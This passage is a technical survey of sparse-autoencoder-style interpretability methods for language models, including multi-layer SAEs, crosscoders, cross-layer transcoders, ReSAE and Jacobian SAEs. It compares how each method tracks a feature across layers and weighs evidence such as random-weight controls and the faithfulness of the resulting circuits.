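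The MLSAE paper gives some evidence that rotation isn't the whole explanation, if each latent has one meaning. It can't distinguish changing content from the TopK effect, because the latent's recorded activation is zero in both cases. One could begin to distinguish them by looking at the latents' scores before TopK is applied. A latent that ranks 40th at the next layer is probably still weakly present, but one that ranks 20,000th probably isn't.

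### Tests of individual latents and a random-weights control

All three explanations concern what individual latents represent, and Lawson and colleagues report no test of that. They don't show that a latent active at layers 2 and 5 responds to the same kind of text at both, which would rule out reused directions. They also don't remove single latents to see whether the model's output changes. When they measure cross-entropy loss, they replace a layer's whole activation vector. This shows that the latents jointly preserve much of what the model uses, but not that any one of them is a meaningful variable.

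The paper also has no control with random weights. A later study by three of its four authors shows why one would be useful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with randomized weights. (An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They used one SAE per layer, with the same default sparsity and expansion factor as the MLSAE.

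For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model explained in writing when each latent was active, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated it. The scores for random and trained transformers were similar, and both were far from the scores for a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between words and activations.

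Latents from the trained and random models still differed in some ways. In trained models, latents at later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens and did not become more complex with depth. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a good average score is insufficient evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute, not that SAEs learn nothing from training.

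The same caution applies to the MLSAE's measurements. In a transformer with random weights, every block also adds its output to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers should be similar there too. If an MLSAE trained on such a transformer also had a single-token ratio of a few per cent, the switching of latents between layers could come from the architecture and the TopK rule. If its latents stayed active across many more layers, that would suggest training the transformer causes the switching, perhaps because trained blocks replace old information with new results.

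## Crosscoders, transcoders and other methods that link layers

An MLSAE can follow a feature through layers only while the feature keeps roughly the same direction. Crosscoders can follow a feature even when its direction changes. Transcoders instead help explain how the model computed the feature.

### One feature under five methods

Suppose the MLP in block 2 writes the feature "this passage is in French" into the residual stream at one token. The feature stays readable after blocks 3, 4 and 5, and then block 6 cancels it. If every method worked perfectly, a researcher would see the following. (An SAE's dictionary is its full set of latents.)

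| Method | Record of the French feature |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Four latents, one in each of the dictionaries for layers 2 to 5, with no link between them |
| MLSAE | One latent, active four times, if the direction holds; several latents if it doesn't |
| Crosscoder | One activation of one latent, which has a decoder vector for each layer |
| Transcoder | One latent for the MLP step at layer 2 that wrote the feature |
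| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | One latent that reads layer 2 and contributes to the MLP output there and, where needed, at later layers |

Transcoders and CLTs predict an MLP's output instead of reconstructing the activation vectors they take in, as SAEs, MLSAEs and crosscoders do, so their latents describe what the model computes rather than what it represents.

This changes the meaning of an inactive latent. The residual stream carries the French feature forward without further computation, so a transcoder has nothing to record at layers 3 to 5, and a CLT latent would contribute almost nothing there unless those MLPs strengthen or alter the feature. An inactive MLSAE latent at layer 4 may mean that the feature has gone, whereas an inactive transcoder latent there may mean only that the MLP did not act on a feature that is still fully present.

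### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders at Anthropic seven weeks after the first MLSAE preprint. A crosscoder takes in a token's activation vectors from several layers together and computes a single list of activation strengths, h, for all of them:

h = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ + b)

x̂_ℓ = W_dec,ℓ h + b_ℓ

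Each layer ℓ has its own encoder and decoder matrices. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty, where d_i,ℓ is the decoder vector of latent i at layer ℓ:

L = Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ‖² + Σ_i h_i Σ_ℓ ‖d_i,ℓ‖

The penalty is the same for one latent with decoder vectors of length 1 at four layers as for four equally active latents with one such vector each. The limited size of the dictionary, rather than the penalty, therefore favours latents that span several layers, because using one latent for four layers leaves three free for other features.

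Lindsey and colleagues contrast this design with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who in 2021 fitted a single dictionary to the residual stream across all layers. Lindsey and colleagues believe this work was the first to track features across layers without defining them in advance. In that shared dictionary, as in an MLSAE, a feature counts as the same at two layers if its direction is the same, whereas in a crosscoder it must be active on the same inputs.

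In a crosscoder, h has no layer index, which is the drawback that led Lawson and colleagues to drop joint encoding. If a latent's decoder vector is twice as long at layer 3 as at layer 2, the latent contributes twice as much at layer 3 for every token. A crosscoder therefore could not have produced the MLSAE's main finding in this form.

A crosscoder can measure how a feature's direction drifts across layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. Most crosscoder latents were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but still changed substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss than the separate SAEs, but at large compute budgets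 it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss.

A related experiment suggests that the drift comes from the MLP. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Latents shared by the two often had rather different directions in each, so the MLP seems to pass on many features with the same content but in a new direction. They present all these results as preliminary.

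In a later study, *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) questioned how many layers crosscoder latents span. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models, then removed one layer at a time from the input and measured how much each latent's activation changed. They summed each latent's changes over the layers and divided by the largest, which gave a score from 1 for dependence on one layer to 8 for equal dependence on all. The average was about 2. The same score calculated from decoder vector lengths was above 7, so the usual way of checking a latent's span had been misleading.

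A latent can score low even if its feature persists across layers. For example, it can read an unchanged feature at one layer and write it to all eight, which gives a score of 1. But the standard crosscoders also did worse than separate SAEs at probing, which tests how well latents identify known concepts, and many of the crosscoder latents responded to surface patterns such as digits.

Demou and colleagues address this with the fmxcoder, which builds each latent's encoder and decoder weights from a common set of patterns across layers and hides random layers from the encoder during training. This roughly doubled the score, but hiding layers directly rewards latents that use several of them. Better evidence comes from the 25–50% lower reconstruction error and the rise of 10 to 30 points in F1, a measure of probing accuracy. The result suggests that in a dictionary shared by all layers, each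 latent's direction could vary from layer to layer but stay related, whereas an MLSAE fixes a single direction and a crosscoder learns unrelated ones.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) to trace circuits through MLPs. An SAE's latents show an MLP's input and output, but not how the input leads to the output. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time, so researchers can trace that step.

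With one transcoder per layer, the duplicate problem returns, because several MLPs in a row may strengthen the same feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used CLTs to merge such repeats. If y_ℓ is the output of the MLP at layer ℓ, a CLT computes:

h_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{j≤ℓ} W_dec,j→ℓ h_j

JumpReLU sets any score below a learned threshold to zero. The second equation says that latents from layer ℓ and every earlier layer add up to predict the MLP output at layer ℓ. The training loss is:

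L = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_i,ℓ‖ · h_i,ℓ)

Here λ and c are constants, and D_i,ℓ is the vector that results from joining all of a latent's decoder vectors end to end.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced the chain to latents at layer 1. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest CLT, which had 10 million latents, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They picked prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases.

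*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a CLT to GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a later year. Earlier work had already traced this behaviour to particular MLP neurons. As expected, some CLT latents promoted larger numbers. But one of the most influential promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90, whereas the known neurons adjust to the starting year. So the CLT found relevant parts but seems to divide the computation differently.

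### The objection that CLTs skip steps

Merging steps helps only if they are repeats of each other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) argues that CLT training also rewards merging distinct steps. The resulting circuit would be unfaithful, meaning that it would not show the steps the model actually takes.

The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty. If a latent has one decoder vector of length 1, and c times its activation is also 1, its penalty is tanh(1), or about 0.76. Adding equally long decoder vectors for three more layers raises their joint length to √4 = 2 and the penalty to tanh(2), or about 0.96. A second latent at a later layer would add another 0.76. The total penalty is therefore much lower when an early latent writes a later layer's answer directly than when a later latent computes it from the intermediate result. The crosscoder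 penalty adds the lengths layer by layer, so it provides no such reduction.

The paper tests the argument on a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A CLT reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any latent at the second layer. Its circuit went straight from the inputs to the answer, like a lookup table, although the network needs its second layer to compute the answer.

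In real models the evidence is less direct, because nobody knows the true circuit. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while in jointly trained per-layer transcoders the active latents were spread evenly across layers. This is consistent with the objection, but also with a model that does much of its computation in early layers. One suggested remedy is to add up the decoder lengths layer by layer, as crosscoders do. In an informal trial on a Qwen 3 model, this made little difference to how active latents were spread.

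Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged the general risk a year before this argument was made. In the Copenhagen example, they noted that Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other in the per-layer version, and that the CLT hid this. They also compared the effects of artificial changes in the original model and in its CLT-based substitute. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. A CLT circuit is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, but its links are less reliable the more layers they span.

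Going back to one transcoder per layer removes the incentive to skip layers but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a toy model that computes absolute values, built to show that a transcoder can match an MLP's output through a different mechanism.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give further evidence of how CLTs divide their latents among layers. Their CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base has a budget of 360 active latents per token. The latents of all layers compete for this budget, rather than each layer getting ten. Layer 16, one of the middle layers that are hard to reconstruct, averaged 14.4 active latents, and the last layer averaged 0.9. Layer 3 averaged 13.8 although it is easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues also attribute to how little of the budget is needed to write to later layers.

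Pooling the budget lowered the average FVU from 27.64% to 27.07% and reduced FVU in the hardest layers by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A CLT with JumpReLU had an FVU of 32.17% even with 452 active latents. The fixed total also made each training step 2.9 times faster when combined with code that skips inactive latents.

An MLSAE allows 32 active latents at every layer, and the small average gain suggests that this fixed limit does little harm. Pooling the budget across layers would also make persistence harder to interpret, since a latent might drop out at layer 3 only because layer 4 used more of the budget.

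### Alternatives to one fixed dictionary

Researchers can train a separate SAE for each layer and try to align them afterwards. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this with SAE Match, which reorders the latents of one SAE so that its decoder vectors are as close as possible to those of another. The method needs only the SAEs' weights and no text. But a reordering gives every latent exactly one partner, so even a feature that the second SAE failed to learn gets a match.

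*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which also shares one dictionary across layers but adds a small router that picks one layer for each token and passes only that layer's vector to the SAE. The French feature would therefore activate at most once per token, at the layer the router chose, so its activations would not show whether it persisted across layers.

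One of their baselines is close to a test of an MLSAE. It replaces the learned router with a uniform distribution over the layers, so the shared SAE trains on all of them equally. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model rated this baseline's latents as easier to interpret than those of an SAE trained on one layer, but its reconstructions changed Llama's predictions more. The learned router did better on both measures. It produced 22.5% more interpretable latents than the baseline SAEs and a 22.3% higher interpretation score at 64 active latents. The comparisons used 100 rated latents per method. They covered only the middle half of the model's layers, so they provide little evidence of how an MLSAE would perform on the first and last layers.

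*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) argues that sharing one autoencoder across layers is too strict, because it may miss abstractions specific to one layer. Its method, S2S, gives each layer its own encoder and decoder but trains each layer's latents to predict those at the next layer. In the first phase, with 64 active latents, each layer learns to predict the next layer's activation vector. In the second phase, with 32 active latents, each layer learns to predict the next layer's latents instead, and training works backwards from the last layer. The last layer, which has no next layer, learns to predict the model's output in both phases. In the French example, S2S would ideally produce four latents, as separate SAEs do, but with learned links between them.

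Across eight models, S2S latents at neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than those of the comparison methods, one of which used a shared encoder with a separate decoder for each layer. Kaneko and colleagues point out that their training directly encourages this correspondence, and rely more on tests in which they changed or removed latents. For Pythia-70m at least, the MLSAE reconstructed the first five layers almost as well as separate SAEs did, though the worry about strict sharing is reasonable. Strict sharing seems to harm reconstruction less than it harms the tracking of features that change direction.

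*RESAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fits an affine map that predicts a later layer's activation vector from an earlier one, then trains the later SAE only on the error left after subtracting that prediction. Once the French feature had first appeared, the map would carry it forward, even if its direction changed, and no later latent would need to record it. An inactive latent would then mean that nothing about the feature was new.

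Poduval and colleagues tested ReSAEs on four layers of Pythia-1.4B, spaced six layers apart. ReSAEs explained 78–86% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs, but preserved the model's predictions better. With 320 active latents per layer and clean inputs to each SAE, replacing all four layers gave a cross-entropy loss of 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. When errors from one replacement fed into the next, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs with 160 or 320 active latents but worse with very few.

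The affine maps explained a large share of the variance at later layers, so much of what an MLSAE encodes at each layer is predictable from earlier layers, even if its latents change. Some features persisting but rotating would produce this result, but a few very strong directions could also account for much of the predictable variance.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), by the same four people as the MLSAE paper, studies computation rather than representations. It trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. In the French example, this could show which input features led the layer-2 MLP to write "French".

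The method relies on the Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives the change in each output latent for a small change in each input latent. Let x be the MLP's input, y its output, and J_ij the slope of output latent i with respect to input latent j. The loss is:

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ_ij |J_ij|

The last term pushes most of the slopes towards zero. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full table of slopes would have about a billion entries for every token. But only k latents are active on each side, so with k = 32 at most 1,024 entries need to be computed. This saving and a hand-derived formula for the slopes make training practical. A pair of Jacobian SAEs for Pythia-70m took 72 minutes to train, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

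On Pythia-410m, a moderate penalty removed most of the large slopes while making reconstruction only slightly worse. A small slope could still accompany a large effect if the relationship between latents were strongly curved. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by subtracting 1 from input latents whose median activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs, the slope predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly.

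They also ran the control with random weights that the MLSAE paper lacks. Jacobians were much sparser in trained transformers than in randomized ones, and the penalty helped more in trained transformers. This is better evidence of learned structure than the interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues found to be similar for both.

A transcoder latent shows that an MLP is doing something related to French, whereas a pair of Jacobian SAEs shows which input features the MLP's output depends on. Farnik and colleagues therefore saw no meaningful way to compare the two methods numerically. So far their method covers one MLP at a time and leaves out attention, so it can't trace the French feature from layer 2 to layer 5.

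### Choosing a method

An MLSAE is the most direct way to find the layers at which a feature is present at a particular token, because it uses the same set of latents at every layer and gives each one a separate activation there. A crosscoder is better for finding how a feature's direction changes with depth. Using both on the same text could help distinguish drift in a feature's direction from a real change in the feature. For example, if a crosscoder latent for French is strong at layers 2 to 5 but the MLSAE uses a different latent at each of those layers, and all four respond to French text, the direction has probably drifted.

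Answering causal questions requires a method that models computation. Jacobian SAEs suit a close study of one MLP, while a CLT gives a shorter, more readable account of how a model processes a whole prompt. Per-layer transcoders are a safer starting point when the intermediate steps matter, such as when checking whether a model calculates an answer or recalls it. Researchers still need to disable the proposed steps in the original model to see whether its answer depends on them. For editing several layers at once, the argument for ReSAE is strongest, because its SAEs use less of their capacity on information that earlier layers already supply.
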